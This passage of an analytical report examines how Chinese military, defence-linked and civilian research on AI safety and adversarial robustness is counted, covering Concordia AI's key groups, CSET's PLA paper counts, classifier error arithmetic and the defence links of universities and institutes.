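Concordia AI also counts research groups. It labels the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guided the work, as anchor authors. A group is "key" if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three frontier safety papers.

The number of key groups is a worse guide to growth than the number of papers, because the threshold for including a group has changed. The 2024 edition lists 11 groups, down from 13 in the first, and Concordia AI attributes the drop to a much higher threshold of three papers in the past year. It removed five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua whose relevant work had the same leader, and added four. The number of papers more than doubled over the same period.

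Concordia AI kept its three-paper rule and took the increase from 11 key groups in May 2024 to 24 in December as a sign that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. But the database by then covered about 20 months instead of 13, and its monthly rates imply that the total had grown from roughly 130 papers to roughly 270. If Concordia AI counted papers from the whole period, many groups would have reached three because they had more time. The number of papers per key group hardly changed, at about 12 in May and 11 in December.

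Between December 2024 and July 2026 the number of key groups rose only from 24 to 28, while monthly output tripled. At 36 to 57 papers a month, a year's output would be about 430 to 680 papers, which at the earlier ratio would give at least 36 key groups. Concordia AI may have raised its threshold for key groups again, or the established groups may be writing a larger share of the papers. EconoTimes reports that 20 of the 28 groups are at universities and that Shanghai AI Lab is a co-author on roughly one paper in ten.

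Concordia AI used researchers' awards and citations to judge quality. Eight of the 11 groups in 2024 had an anchor author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked among the top 2 percent of scientists in their field by citations. Concordia AI calls these measures incomplete and lagging. The citation ranking covers citations only to the end of 2022, and the first papers in the database are from April 2023, so the ranking is evidence that established scientists have taken up the subject but cannot reflect the safety papers themselves.

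None of the key groups named in the 2024 edition is part of the PLA or the Seven Sons. They include labs at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, as well as Shanghai AI Lab, ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. IAPS, an American think tank, describes Shanghai AI Lab as a government-backed institution that mainly supports the Chinese AI industry, which is not in itself a defence tie. Civilian groups may still have such ties, because large Chinese universities can do civilian and military work at the same time. Concordia AI's lists cover each group's publications but not who else it works for, and nobody seems to have published a group-by-group check for defence contracts or joint laboratories.

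The definition of a key group also makes military involvement hard to see. If a researcher from NUDT were the third of eight authors, they would not be an anchor author, and the paper would count only towards the civilian professor listed last. The papers themselves would be more informative. There are only a few hundred, so one person could check every author's affiliation against a list of PLA institutions in a week or two. This would show whether the PLA takes part in frontier safety research at all.

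### Hand selection compared with a classifier

Someone who reads an abstract can distinguish a paper about attacking a model from one that uses a GAN to make training images, but ETO's software may be unable to. About 27 percent of the papers that ETO's safety classifier picks are irrelevant, according to labels by ETO's staff. Concordia AI's description of its 2024 method gives no comparable error rate, but anyone who doubts an entry can look it up in the database and read the paper. ETO counts too many papers to check them all this way.

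Hand selection is also quicker for recent work, where ETO's figures may be incomplete. Concordia AI had counted the papers from April 2026 by 14 July, when its *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced the new edition and a website for exploring the data.

The lists are short, so shares calculated from them are unstable. In a month like April 2026, one paper in ten is about six papers, so two more or fewer would noticeably change Shanghai AI Lab's share. A breakdown by subject and institution would leave most cells with one paper or none.

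Outsiders also cannot easily repeat Concordia AI's selection. ETO can run the same classifier, with the same errors, on papers from every year and country. Concordia AI selects only Chinese papers, so its database has no American or British figure for comparison. The host of Cognitive Revolution estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month, a range too wide to show whether China is behind or by how much. For a proper comparison, someone would have to apply Concordia AI's rules to papers from other countries. ETO's staff often disagreed when they only had to mark papers as relevant or not, and Concordia AI's readers also have to decide whether a model is at the frontier and whether the Chinese contribution is substantial.

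## Papers by authors in the Chinese military and police

ETO, ASPI and Concordia AI each start with a subject and then look at who wrote the papers. In March 2021, Murdick and colleagues at CSET instead collected the papers that people in China's military and police had published from 2010 to 2019, then worked out how many were about AI and on which topics. They found about 55,000 AI papers, 93 percent of them available only in Chinese, so the English-language country totals miss most of what the PLA publishes. They did not count papers on robustness or on attacks against AI, and nobody seems to have done so since.

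### Finding the authors

The brief covers the PLA; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police; and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with riots, terrorism and disasters and supports the PLA in war. Murdick and colleagues searched the affiliations on each paper for the names of these organizations and their components, and counted the paper if at least one author matched.

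The quality of such a search depends on its list of names. CSET published one in a later supplement to the brief, which extends the counts to 2020 for selected organisations. The list gives the Chinese and English names of 37 universities run by the PLA, including many old names, because the PLA has reorganised its schools. The Air Force's flight colleges alone take up more than a dozen entries. For names that other countries also use, such as National Defence University, CSET added "China" or "PLA" to the search.

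The supplement also looks at the Equipment Development Department and the Strategic Support Force, which CSET considers key drivers of the PLA's AI work. The Strategic Support Force handled space, cyber and electronic warfare at the time. CSET found few AI papers from either body between 2010 and 2020, and none outside CNKI. It suggests that their staff may publish under other affiliations, or that their research is classified. Either explanation would affect a count of robustness papers, since people in such bodies are presumably among those who decide whether an AI system is fit for a weapon.

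Other papers count as military although they have little to do with war. About 12 percent of the AI papers have an author at a hospital or other medical body belonging to one of the forces. If a radiologist at a naval hospital trains a model to find tumours and tests it on noisy scans, the paper counts as PLA research on robustness, but it is not evidence of how well the Navy's missiles perform.

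### Deciding what counts as AI

A paper counted as AI if its title, abstract or full text contained at least one term from a bilingual list, according to CSET's supplement. CSET also had a trained classifier, but it worked only on English text. A keyword search let the analysts treat both languages the same way.

Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, print a list of 104 English and 35 Chinese terms that CSET developed in 2019 and 2020. This is presumably the same list or close to it. The Chinese terms include 神经网络 (neural network), 模式识别 (pattern recognition) and 人机交互 (human–computer interaction). A study of cockpit displays could qualify through the last term without involving any machine learning.

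Schoeberl and colleagues tested the keyword search on papers from a preprint server where authors and editors label each paper by subject. Of the papers it returned, 79 percent were about AI. It found 62 percent of the AI papers on the server, but only half of the papers from 13 leading AI conferences. They did not test the Chinese terms on Chinese papers, so the error rate is unknown for the 93 percent of the military papers that are in Chinese. They also searched only titles and abstracts. Searching the full text as well would find more AI papers, but also more papers that only mention a neural network in passing.

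A keyword list's accuracy also depends on when the papers were written. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) found in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* that an earlier CSET list, written in 2019, worked best on papers from that year and steadily worse on older ones. A list that misses a larger share of old papers than new ones makes a field appear to grow faster than it does. CSET says its bilingual list covers what researchers called AI before deep learning, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

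### Papers that appeared only in Chinese

Authors in the three forces published 715,884 papers on all subjects from 2010 to 2019. Of these, 597,753 (83 percent) were in Chinese venues. The imbalance is greater for AI, with 51,602 papers available only in CNKI and 3,734 published elsewhere, mostly in English.

The brief used CNKI's journal collection, China Academic Journals. East View, which distributes it in the United States, says it has over 60 million full-text articles from more than 10,000 journals and covers 99.9 percent of academic journals published in mainland China. This is a seller's figure, and it almost certainly excludes journals that the PLA circulates only internally. The brief also left out CNKI's collections of dissertations and conference proceedings. A doctoral thesis from NUDT on deceiving target recognisers would be missing unless its author had also turned it into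 a journal article.

CSET added CNKI to its corpus, and its *Counting AI Research* warns that totals with and without CNKI may differ. A count without CNKI would have included only about one in fifteen of the military's AI papers.

Most of those 3,734 papers are in the same research clusters as the Chinese-language papers, according to Murdick and colleagues, so they do not seem to belong to a separate research programme. The others add 742 AI clusters in which the forces had no papers in CNKI, with the largest relative gain in language processing. These papers average fewer than two per cluster, which is too few to show what the forces care about most.

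In 2018, the Seven Sons published more AI papers outside CNKI (3,802) than in it (3,781) for the first time. The PLA's own universities still published more in CNKI through 2020, although their papers elsewhere had been increasing since 2017. A ranking that uses only English-language papers will therefore overstate the Seven Sons' output relative to that of the PLA's own institutions.

### More AI papers while other research shrank

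From 2017 to 2019, AI papers by authors in the Chinese military and police increased by about 18 percent a year, while their papers on all subjects fell by about 3 percent a year. Over the two years, this added 1,116 AI papers and reduced the total by just under 1,900. These figures imply that AI's share of their publications rose from roughly 9 percent to 13 percent.

Missing papers may account for part of the overall fall. Murdick and colleagues ran their searches in October 2020, when the databases may still have lacked some papers from 2019, and the worldwide total in the same databases also fell by just under 2 percent a year. If late records explain some of the decline, the forces' AI output was growing even faster than 18 percent. Missing names for reorganised schools could also have lowered the totals, but they would have removed AI papers as well as others, so they can't explain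 why AI output rose while the total fell.

An ageing keyword list might explain a little of the growth in AI papers, but probably not 18 percent a year over so short a period. CSET notes that the rise coincided with the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI. By 2020, AI papers made up 19 percent of all publications from PLA-run universities and 32 percent of those from the Ministry of Public Security.

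### What the papers were about

Murdick and colleagues based their analysis of topics on 49,105 of the AI papers in CNKI. PLA authors contributed to 94 percent of them, Ministry of Public Security authors to 5 percent and People's Armed Police authors to 3 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some papers have authors from more than one of these organizations.

They then kept the clusters in which at least a quarter of papers were about AI, and sorted these by type of application. That left 13,093 papers, or 27 percent. Most papers that matched an AI keyword were thus in clusters mainly about other subjects, such as a branch of engineering in which a few authors had tried a neural network. The 51,602 total is better read as the number of papers that use or mention AI than as the number that try to advance it.

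| Force | General AI | Computer vision | Language processing | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground Force and central PLA bodies | 3,190 | 2,963 | 283 | 304 |
| Air Force | 1,217 | 650 | 14 | 45 |
| Navy | 1,122 | 628 | 26 | 123 |
| Rocket Force | 696 | 603 | 7 | 54 |
| Ministry of Public Security | 285 | 470 | 47 | 9 |
| People's Armed Police | 151 | 189 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 6,661 | 5,503 | 383 | 546 |

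The row for the Ground Force includes NUDT, the Academy of Military Sciences and other bodies outside the services, so it is a poor measure of the army's own output. The totals are sums of the rows, so a paper with authors from two forces may be counted twice.

Overall, the general category has more papers than computer vision, which Murdick and colleagues call the most active subfield. The general category holds everything that did not fit the other three. Computer vision has ten times as many papers as robotics, but it is the largest category only for the two police forces. In the Air Force and the Navy, the general category is nearly twice the size of computer vision.

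The breakdown has no category for robustness, adversarial machine learning or verification. A paper on hiding a tank from an image recogniser would presumably fall under computer vision, along with papers on recognising tanks. A paper on poisoning training data would probably fall under the general category, which also covers missile targeting, path planning and the detection of computer intrusions.

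Some of the clusters that Murdick and colleagues describe concern unreliable inputs. The Air Force is most active in one on evidence theory, with 106 papers. Evidence theory is a set of rules for combining uncertain reports from several sources, such as a radar return that suggests a bomber and a camera image that suggests an airliner. Naval authors write about filtering clutter out of radar signals. One of the Rocket Force's two largest clusters is about helping missile defences tell an incoming warhead from the objects travelling with it, some of which may be decoys.

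This is research on robustness in the broad sense that includes noise and unfamiliar conditions. Much of it uses methods older than deep learning, and none of it, as described, involves an attack on a trained model. It suggests that PLA engineers treated noise and deception as ordinary problems of target recognition.

### An English-language study with the opposite result

Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre (2022), in *Military Applications of Machine Learning*, searched Web of Science for papers up to 2021 that contained both "machine learning" and a word beginning with "military", and kept 525 after removing irrelevant results. The United States, China, Britain and South Korea led in publications and citations, and American universities and the US Army were the dominant institutions.

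The Chinese forces alone had published 3,734 AI papers outside CNKI by 2019, seven times as many as this whole collection. The gap comes mostly from the search. An engineer at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University can write about recognising aircraft without using the word "military", while an American psychiatrist who predicts stress disorders in veterans will almost certainly use it. Psychological disorders and military medicine are two of the five groups of themes that Galán and colleagues found, so the American lead in their data is poor evidence about weapons research.

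Galán and colleagues' study, unlike CSET's, has adversarial examples as a separate theme among the papers published since 2016. But Galán and colleagues give no country or institution figures for that theme, and with so few papers in total, any such figures would be tiny.

### Why the two labels are hard to combine

Robustness papers are probably rare among CSET's military papers, so even an accurate robustness classifier would be wrong about many of the papers it flagged.

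Suppose there are 50,000 military AI papers, of which 500 are truly about robustness. A classifier finds 80 percent of those 500 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It returns:

500 × 0.80 = 400 papers that belong

49,500 × 0.01 = 495 papers that do not

The analyst would report 895 robustness papers when the true number is 500. More than half of the 895 would be wrongly included, far more than the 100 robustness papers that the classifier missed.

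In general, if p is the share of papers that are truly on the subject, r the share of those that the classifier finds, and f the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged papers that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If 1 percent of papers are on the subject, and a classifier flags 80 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest, 45 percent of the papers it flags will be on the subject. If 20 percent of papers were on the subject, the figure would be 95 percent. The classifier's precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to its precision on military papers unless the subject is about as common in both.

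CSET's classifier for AI papers shows how large the effect can be. Schoeberl and colleagues tested it on 234,353 papers, of which 37,136, or 16 percent, were about AI. It found 87 percent of the AI papers, and 89 percent of the papers it flagged were about AI. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the other papers. A robustness classifier with the same 87 and 2 percent rates, run on the hypothetical 50,000 papers, would return 435 robustness papers and about 1,000 others, so only about 30 percent of its results would be right.

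ETO's safety classifier would have the same problem. ETO tested it on articles its staff had gathered as possibly relevant to AI safety, so relevant articles were far more common in the test set than they are likely to be among papers by PLA engineers.

False positives also distort trends and comparisons. If the number of military AI papers grew by 18 percent in a year while the number on robustness stayed at 500, the classifier's count of robustness papers would still rise by 10 percent, from 895 to 985. If the Ministry of Public Security had published nothing on robustness, the classifier would still label about 25 of the ministry's roughly 2,450 papers as robustness research.

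Chinese military vocabulary probably raises the false-positive rate. The word for "adversarial" in "adversarial examples", 对抗 (duikang), also means confrontation or countermeasures. It appears in 电子对抗 (electronic warfare) and 红蓝对抗 (an exercise between a red force and a blue one). The word for robustness, 鲁棒性 (lubangxing), is a transliteration of the English. Control engineers used it long before researchers applied it to image classifiers, so a search for it will also return papers on keeping missiles steady in a crosswind. These terms are less ambiguous in civilian computer science, where any classifier used to find relevant papers would most likely have learned them.

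An analyst who knew both error rates could work backwards to the true number T from the number flagged F and the total number of papers N:

T = (F − fN) / (r − f)

With 895 flagged papers, the estimate is 500 if f, the share of off-topic papers wrongly flagged, is 1 percent, but only about 185 if f is 1.5 percent. Vocabulary alone might easily cause that half-point difference. Measuring f to within half a point would require reading about 1,500 randomly chosen off-topic papers.

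It would be easier to read the 895 flagged papers and remove the wrong ones, which would leave 400. The classifier also missed 100 robustness papers, about one in 490 of the papers it did not flag. Finding them by random sampling would take far more reading than checking the flagged papers, so a careful analyst would report 400 as a minimum.

The example also assumes that the 50,000 papers include every relevant one. The robustness classifier runs only on papers that match the AI keyword list, so it can't find any that the list misses. If the Chinese terms found 62 percent of relevant papers, as the English ones did in testing, and the classifier found 80 percent of those, the two steps together would find only about half. The list probably misses few papers on adversarial examples, because they nearly always mention neural networks or deep learning. It would miss more of the older work on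 decoys and clutter, which may use none of the listed terms.

### No joint count since 2021

No published study appears to give the number of papers by PLA authors on robustness or adversarial machine learning. CSET's supplement seems to be the only update of the 2021 brief. It stops at 2020 and counts AI papers without dividing them by topic.

Strider Technologies' *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025) also starts from affiliation, but counts collaborations in science and technology between researchers at US organisations and at more than 50 Chinese institutes. The company, which sells intelligence on such ties, found more than 100,000 instances since 2017. It calls the institutes PLA-affiliated, but "defence-linked" is more accurate because they include the Seven Sons and state conglomerates. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* does not attempt a count, but uses 59 Chinese articles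 from 2020 to 2022 to identify what defence experts consider the obstacles to China's military use of AI.

CSET was probably closest to being able to count the PLA's research on AI robustness in 2022. By then, Toner and Acharya had identified three research clusters on robustness, Murdick and colleagues had published the technical details of their searches, and CSET's corpus still included CNKI. Counting the PLA authors in the three clusters would have taken a fairly simple database query. It would also have avoided most false positives, since about 96 percent of the papers in the largest cluster were relevant. The result would still have been too low, because the PLA's engineers may not cite the mainstream papers on adversarial examples.

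That query can no longer be run in the same form because ETO's current corpus lacks the Chinese journals. A researcher with access to CNKI could still do the work by hand. Reading the titles and abstracts of 895 flagged papers would take roughly a working week, at two or three minutes per paper.

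## Which defence-linked institutions publish on robustness and security

ETO's ten most prolific organisations in adversarial machine learning include seven universities that China's defence-industry agency helps to supervise, but no PLA body and none of the Seven Sons. The defence system therefore looks either absent from the top of the field or dominant there, depending on which institutions an analyst counts as part of it.

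### Three boundaries

The narrowest definition of "defence-linked" includes only PLA bodies, such as NUDT, the Academy of Military Sciences and the service academies. It is the easiest to justify because these institutions belong to the armed forces.

A wider definition of "defence-linked" also includes the Seven Sons and the state defence conglomerates. The Seven Sons are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Joske (2019) argues in *China Defence Universities Tracker* that they are more accurately called defence universities than civilian ones. Harbin Institute of Technology spent 52 percent of its research budget on defence in 2018, and Beihang spends roughly 60 percent.

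The widest boundary also includes universities that the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) supervises jointly with another authority. SASTIND is the agency through which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the defence industry. Joske found 101 agreements since 1999 in which SASTIND or its predecessor committed to "jointly construct" 61 universities with the ministries or provinces that run them. Under these agreements, SASTIND pays for defence-related research, helps set up defence laboratories and makes it easier for the universities to join military projects.

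The table applies the three boundaries to ETO's list, using Joske's 2019 list of universities under SASTIND.

| Organisation | Articles, 2019–2024 | Narrowest boundary that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 545 | None |
| Tsinghua University | 384 | SASTIND-supervised |
| University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | 355 | None |
| Zhejiang University | 341 | SASTIND-supervised |
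| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 285 | SASTIND-supervised |
| Nanyang Technological University (Singapore) | 282 | None |
| Xidian University | 227 | SASTIND-supervised |
| University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) | 219 | SASTIND-supervised |
| Peking University | 218 | SASTIND-supervised |
| Wuhan University | 204 | SASTIND-supervised |

Under either of the narrower boundaries, none of the paper credits on the list are defence-linked. Under the widest, 1,878 of 3,060 are, or 61 percent. ETO uses full counting, so a paper with several institutions is credited once to each. The ranking for most-cited articles is similar, with six of its ten organisations on the SASTIND list, including Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which is not in the table.

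Xidian and UESTC are hard to classify because both SASTIND and the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) supervise them. CETC is a defence conglomerate and China's leading maker of military electronics, such as radars. Joske counts nine universities supervised by defence conglomerates. If such universities are grouped with the conglomerates, the middle boundary includes two of the ten organisations and about 15 percent of the credits.

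The Chinese Academy of Sciences falls outside all three boundaries, mainly because it is a network of research institutes and the third boundary covers only universities. But at least one of its institutes, the underwater-robot laboratory in Shenyang that Murdick and colleagues describe, works closely with the defence industry and the Navy. Adding the Academy and its university would raise the defence-linked share to 91 percent and leave out only the Singaporean university.

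### What a place outside the top ten means

ETO's public list stops at ten organisations, and any organisation missing from it has at most 204 articles. The list could therefore omit a lot of defence research. If each of the Seven Sons had 150 articles, none of them would appear, but together they would have 1,050 credits, nearly twice the Chinese Academy of Sciences' total.

ETO also ranks companies, and no defence conglomerate is in that top ten either. Tencent leads the Chinese firms with 128 articles, and Nvidia is tenth with 32. The conglomerates' research is spread over many separately named, numbered institutes, which ETO's corpus does not group under the parent company. CETC could therefore have a few dozen articles at each of several institutes and still not make the top ten.

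### ASPI's tracker and its 2025 expansion

Joske's list of SASTIND universities comes from the research for ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker, a public database that opened in November 2019. ASPI built it mainly from the Chinese-language websites of universities and government agencies. The first edition rated each institution's risk to foreign partners as low, medium, high or very high. It rated 92 as very high risk: 52 PLA institutions, 20 civilian universities, 12 conglomerates and eight institutions belonging to the security and intelligence agencies.

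ASPI bases the ratings on factors such as the number of defence laboratories and defence research topics, the type of supervising agency, links with the defence industry, and known cases of espionage. Each entry begins with the main reasons for its rating. The ratings estimate the chance that a foreign partner's work will help the Chinese military. ASPI did not design them to classify papers, and a university can have a high rating for its submarine research even if its computer scientists have no connection to the Navy.

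In September 2025 ASPI enlarged the database to more than 180 institutions. According to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), over 60 entries gained new material on research rankings, Russian partners, ties to the conglomerates and new centres for dual-use (civilian and military) technology. ASPI also revised its risk ratings, which The Strategist's *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker* attributes to a finding that dozens of leading universities had deepened their research partnerships with state-owned defence manufacturers.

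The expansion also added profiles of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and ten of its institutes, which began to fill the largest gap in the first edition. ASPI added 16 more institutes in September 2026, including those for automation, computing technology, information engineering and software. These four are among the most likely to publish on attacks against AI. But the Academy has more than 140 institutes, and ASPI gives neither the Academy nor its institutes a risk rating. An analyst who wants to split ETO's 545 articles into defence-linked and civilian ones would have to judge each institute from its profile.

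ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker is no longer independent of publication counts, because its new research rankings come from ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, which ranks institutions by their highly cited papers. A high ranking for Beihang in drone research, for example, would partly reflect how much Beihang publishes. The evidence of military ties is also getting harder to check. After the 2019 edition came out, Chinese universities and government agencies deleted some of the web pages it cited. ASPI kept the dead links because some were the last public trace of details such as a university's security clearance.

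### Supervision is a matter of degree

Each boundary counts an institution as either wholly inside or wholly outside, but Joske's figures show that defence involvement varies by degree. UESTC spent about 30 percent of its research budget on defence in 2015, about half Beihang's share. In 2017, 16.4 percent of its graduates who found work went into the defence sector, compared with just under 30 percent at the Seven Sons. It has ten designated defence research areas, including anti-jamming technology, and at least seven defence laboratories. Joske concludes that it has more in common with the Seven Sons than with a typical Chinese university. The boundary that includes UESTC also includes Peking University and Fuzhou University, for which he gives no comparable spending figures.

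One alternative is to weight each university's papers by the defence share of its research spending. UESTC's 219 articles would then count as about 66. This is probably too high, because defence budgets pay for hardware and classified work that never leads to an English-language article, but it is likely closer to the true figure than 0 or 219.

The third boundary can also distort trends. SASTIND and its predecessor signed 57 of the 101 agreements in the five years before Joske's report, including at least 38 in 2016. An analyst who added each university from the date of its agreement would find a jump in defence-linked research in 2016 even if no one's research had changed. It is better to use one fixed list of universities for every year.

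Widening the boundary to every university with security credentials for classified weapons projects would make it too broad to be useful, since more than 150 had them by November 2017. But the narrower list misses some relevant institutions. Shenzhen University is not on Joske's SASTIND list, yet he cites a statement by its National Laboratory of Automatic Target Recognition that it accepted the leadership of the PLA's former armaments department and SASTIND's predecessor. Research on fooling image recognisers applies more directly to automatic target recognition than to any other military task.

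### Four institutions closer to the weapons

NUDT, the Academy of Military Sciences, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical are more relevant to the military's own AI than Tsinghua, but ETO's list does not extend to them.

In *Current Status and Trends in Image Anti-Forensics Research*, Lu, Liu and Zhang (2024) counted papers in a neighbouring field, which studies how to make forged images pass the software that detects forgeries. Many of the methods are attacks on neural networks, and the search terms included "adversarial image" and "attack detector". Lu and colleagues found 1,760 English-language papers in Web of Science from 2000 to February 2024, including 544 from the United States and 393 from China. Among Chinese institutions, NUDT and Tsinghua had 15 papers each, and Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology had 12 each.

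| Boundary | ETO's top ten, adversarial machine learning | Chinese top ten, image anti-forensics |
|---|---|---|
| PLA bodies | 0 organisations, 0 credits | 1 organisation, 15 papers |
| Plus Seven Sons and conglomerates | 0 organisations, 0 credits | 3 organisations, 39 papers |
| Plus SASTIND-supervised universities | 7 organisations, 1,878 credits | 7 organisations, 118 papers |

NUDT's 15 papers are 3.8 percent of the Chinese total. The same share of ETO's 8,984 Chinese articles would be about 340, enough for fourth or fifth place, but NUDT isn't in ETO's top ten, so its share there is at most 2.3 percent. NUDT may be more interested in forged images than in attacks on AI generally, or it may publish more of its other work in Chinese.

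The numbers are too small to distinguish between these explanations, and they are not very reliable. Lu and colleagues credit the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 51 papers in one passage and 37 in another, a difference of 14, which is almost as large as NUDT's total. Their search also included the phrase "avoid detection", which malware researchers use in work that need not involve images.

The Academy of Military Sciences is missing from both rankings. An older version of the academy's entry in ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker* lists centres for artificial intelligence and unmanned systems under one of the academy's institutes. The entry gives this institute two English names, the National Innovation Institute for Defense Technology and the National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Institute, for the same Chinese name. A search for "Academy of Military Sciences" will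 not find a paper that gives only one of these names.

Northwestern Polytechnical University has a longer record in target recognition. Joske mentions a target recognition specialist there who sat on three PLA advisory committees, two of which had partly censored names. In November 2026 ASPI added the university's Computer Vision and Image Processing Laboratory to its list of major defence laboratories. These ties make it likely that some people at the university study how recognition systems fail, but they do not show how many papers result or what share deals with attacks, defences, verification or testing.

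### Laboratory names

A laboratory's name on a paper is better evidence of a defence link than a university's. Kharon's *Understanding Ties Between China's Research Institutions and the PLA* gives Xidian University as an example. Xidian teaches economics and foreign languages, which have no direct military significance, but it also hosts a defence laboratory for antennas and microwave technology that SASTIND and the PLA's Equipment Development Department jointly manage.

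These laboratories are easy to overlook because their English names often leave out the word "defence". For example, the Chinese name of one UESTC laboratory means Defence Science and Technology Key Laboratory of Communications Anti-Jamming Technology, but its English name is the National Key Laboratory of Science and Technology on Communications. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) keeps a database that matches the Chinese names with the English ones.

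Wuhan University's Key Laboratory of Aerospace Information Security and Trusted Computing works on a subject closer to that of ETO's list. It belongs to a class of defence laboratories that the Ministry of Education approves, and Joske reports accusations that it carried out cyberattacks for the PLA. Some of Wuhan's 204 articles may come from this laboratory, and the rest may come from computer scientists who have never dealt with the military. A reader could separate them using the full addresses on the papers.

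Even specialists' lists of defence-linked institutions contain guesses. CASI's database labels China Medical University as military-affiliated, but one of the compilers noted beside the entry that they were unsure why it was there and assumed it did some kind of military biotechnology. The database gives the same label to Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, where Lu and colleagues work, so by that standard their study of who publishes on image anti-forensics would count as defence-linked research.

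### A nuclear institute on a paper about weather and methane

*Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) is about how small changes to the input make neural networks fail, and the first institution it lists is the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology in Xi'an. Anyone who looked only at the title and that address would be alarmed.

*Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology (NINT)*, a March 2000 profile by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an institute of more than 700 researchers that provided diagnostic support for China's nuclear weapons tests. The US government put the institute on its Entity List in May 1999, so exporters need a licence to supply it. This is enough to call the institute defence-linked, but not to establish that it is a PLA unit. The profile does not describe the institute's chain of command, and even if it did,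 an account from 2000 would be weak evidence of its current status.

The paper is about civilian science. Zhang and colleagues compared how five AI models responded to random errors in their input and to errors of the same size designed to push them towards a wrong answer. The models forecast the weather, calculated the forces within methane molecules, worked out the air pressure on a wing, described matter at extreme temperatures, and chose which antenna beam a mobile phone should use. Small random errors in the wing's surface coordinates usually left the calculated pressures within 10 percent of the correct values, while targeted errors put them up to 20 percent off. The weather model came from a public code repository.

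Only two of the 17 authors give the nuclear institute as their address. Four are at Xi'an Jiaotong University, including the corresponding author. Northwestern Polytechnical, Xidian and Central China Normal University have two each, and the others include people at a meteorological centre in Beijing and a research institute in Tokyo.

How much of the paper counts as defence-linked depends on which institutions are included and how authorship is counted. Full counting assigns one whole paper to every category with at least one author. With fractional counting, and treating the nuclear institute as a PLA body, the PLA's share is 2/17, or 0.12. Adding Northwestern Polytechnical raises the defence-linked share to 0.24, and adding the SASTIND-supervised universities (Xidian, Xi'an Jiaotong and Peking) raises it to 0.61. If the institute is not a PLA body, the PLA's share is zero, but the paper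 is still defence-linked under full counting because of Northwestern Polytechnical. Concordia AI's method, which looks at the last two or three authors, would miss the nuclear institute.

The paper has some military interest, but it would be a mistake to report it as a weapons institute learning to attack AI. The Northwestern Polytechnical authors belong to its School of Aeronautics, which, according to CASI, co-hosts a defence key laboratory on the aerodynamics of wings and blades. Zhang and colleagues mention deliberate interference with satellite sensors as one possible source of errors in weather data. The nuclear institute may also want to know whether a neural network can safely replace a physics calculation, since China no longer carries out nuclear test explosions. This is speculation, but it fits the paper better than the idea that the institute wants to fool enemy drones.

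### Co-authors and what they prove

Defence-linked and civilian institutions often publish together. Lu and colleagues found NUDT and Beihang in the same close network of Chinese co-authors as Tsinghua, Zhejiang and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If the PLA total rose under full counting but stayed flat under fractional counting, that would suggest military authors were joining more civilian projects rather than doing more research of their own.

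The argument over foreign co-authors has been sharper because American research funding depends on it. In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) searched for papers that US institutions had written with laboratories the Chinese government designates as defence laboratories. They found nearly 1,800 from January 2019 to July 2025, involving 45 laboratories. An earlier search by Stoff, over nearly the same period, included any Chinese institution affiliated with the military or supporting defence research, and found approximately 27,000 articles, about 15 times as many.

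The narrow search gives stronger evidence that each paper is linked to defence, but it skews the overall picture of the research. About a third of the 1,800 papers involve three laboratories that work on materials for military aerospace. A study of AI robustness limited to designated defence laboratories might find very little, because much of the relevant work could come from ordinary computer science departments.

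COGR, an association of American research universities, objects that a shared byline does not show how deep a collaboration was, or whether there was a meaningful one. It adds that the address on a paper may not be where the author worked during the research, since publication can lag well behind the work. Stoff and colleagues concede much of this, and they add case studies because, they write, co-authorship statistics offer little insight into the nature of a partnership. But they assume that working with a designated defence laboratory is a critical risk even if the research is basic or civilian.

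The two sides are partly answering different questions. A university deciding whether to accept a partner can reasonably give weight to the institution, because the partner may later use what it learns for something else. Someone trying to find out what the PLA is working on needs to know the purpose of the research, so COGR's objection is much more serious in that case. The publication delay matters less there because, over several years, it mostly shifts papers from one year to another, although authors who have recently moved to or from a military institution will be in the wrong category.

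Affiliation is also a poor guide to funding. Of the 1,800 papers that Stoff and colleagues found, 313 acknowledge money from the US government. Joske describes a researcher from China's nuclear weapons programme who worked as a visiting scholar at the California Institute of Technology and published on a type of explosive used to detonate nuclear warheads. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work. An analyst relying on the researcher's employer would have been right that the subject had military value but wrong to infer that China's military funded the research.

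Affiliations can also hide military authors. Joske reports that the PLA sent more than 2,500 scientists to train and work at foreign universities between 2007 and 2017, some under civilian cover. A paper on which such a scientist gave a civilian address would be missing from every count of PLA papers.

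## What Chinese military authors write about AI weaknesses

The affiliations on a paper show where its authors work, but not what they think of the AI their employers are building. Three studies have looked for those views by closely reading between 58 and 130 Chinese defence articles each. All three found authors who worry that an enemy could fool or break into the PLA's AI, and that the PLA has too little data to train it well. The studies differ on how much these authors fear that AI could start or widen a war, and most of that difference seems to come from which journals the researchers read.

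### Choosing the articles

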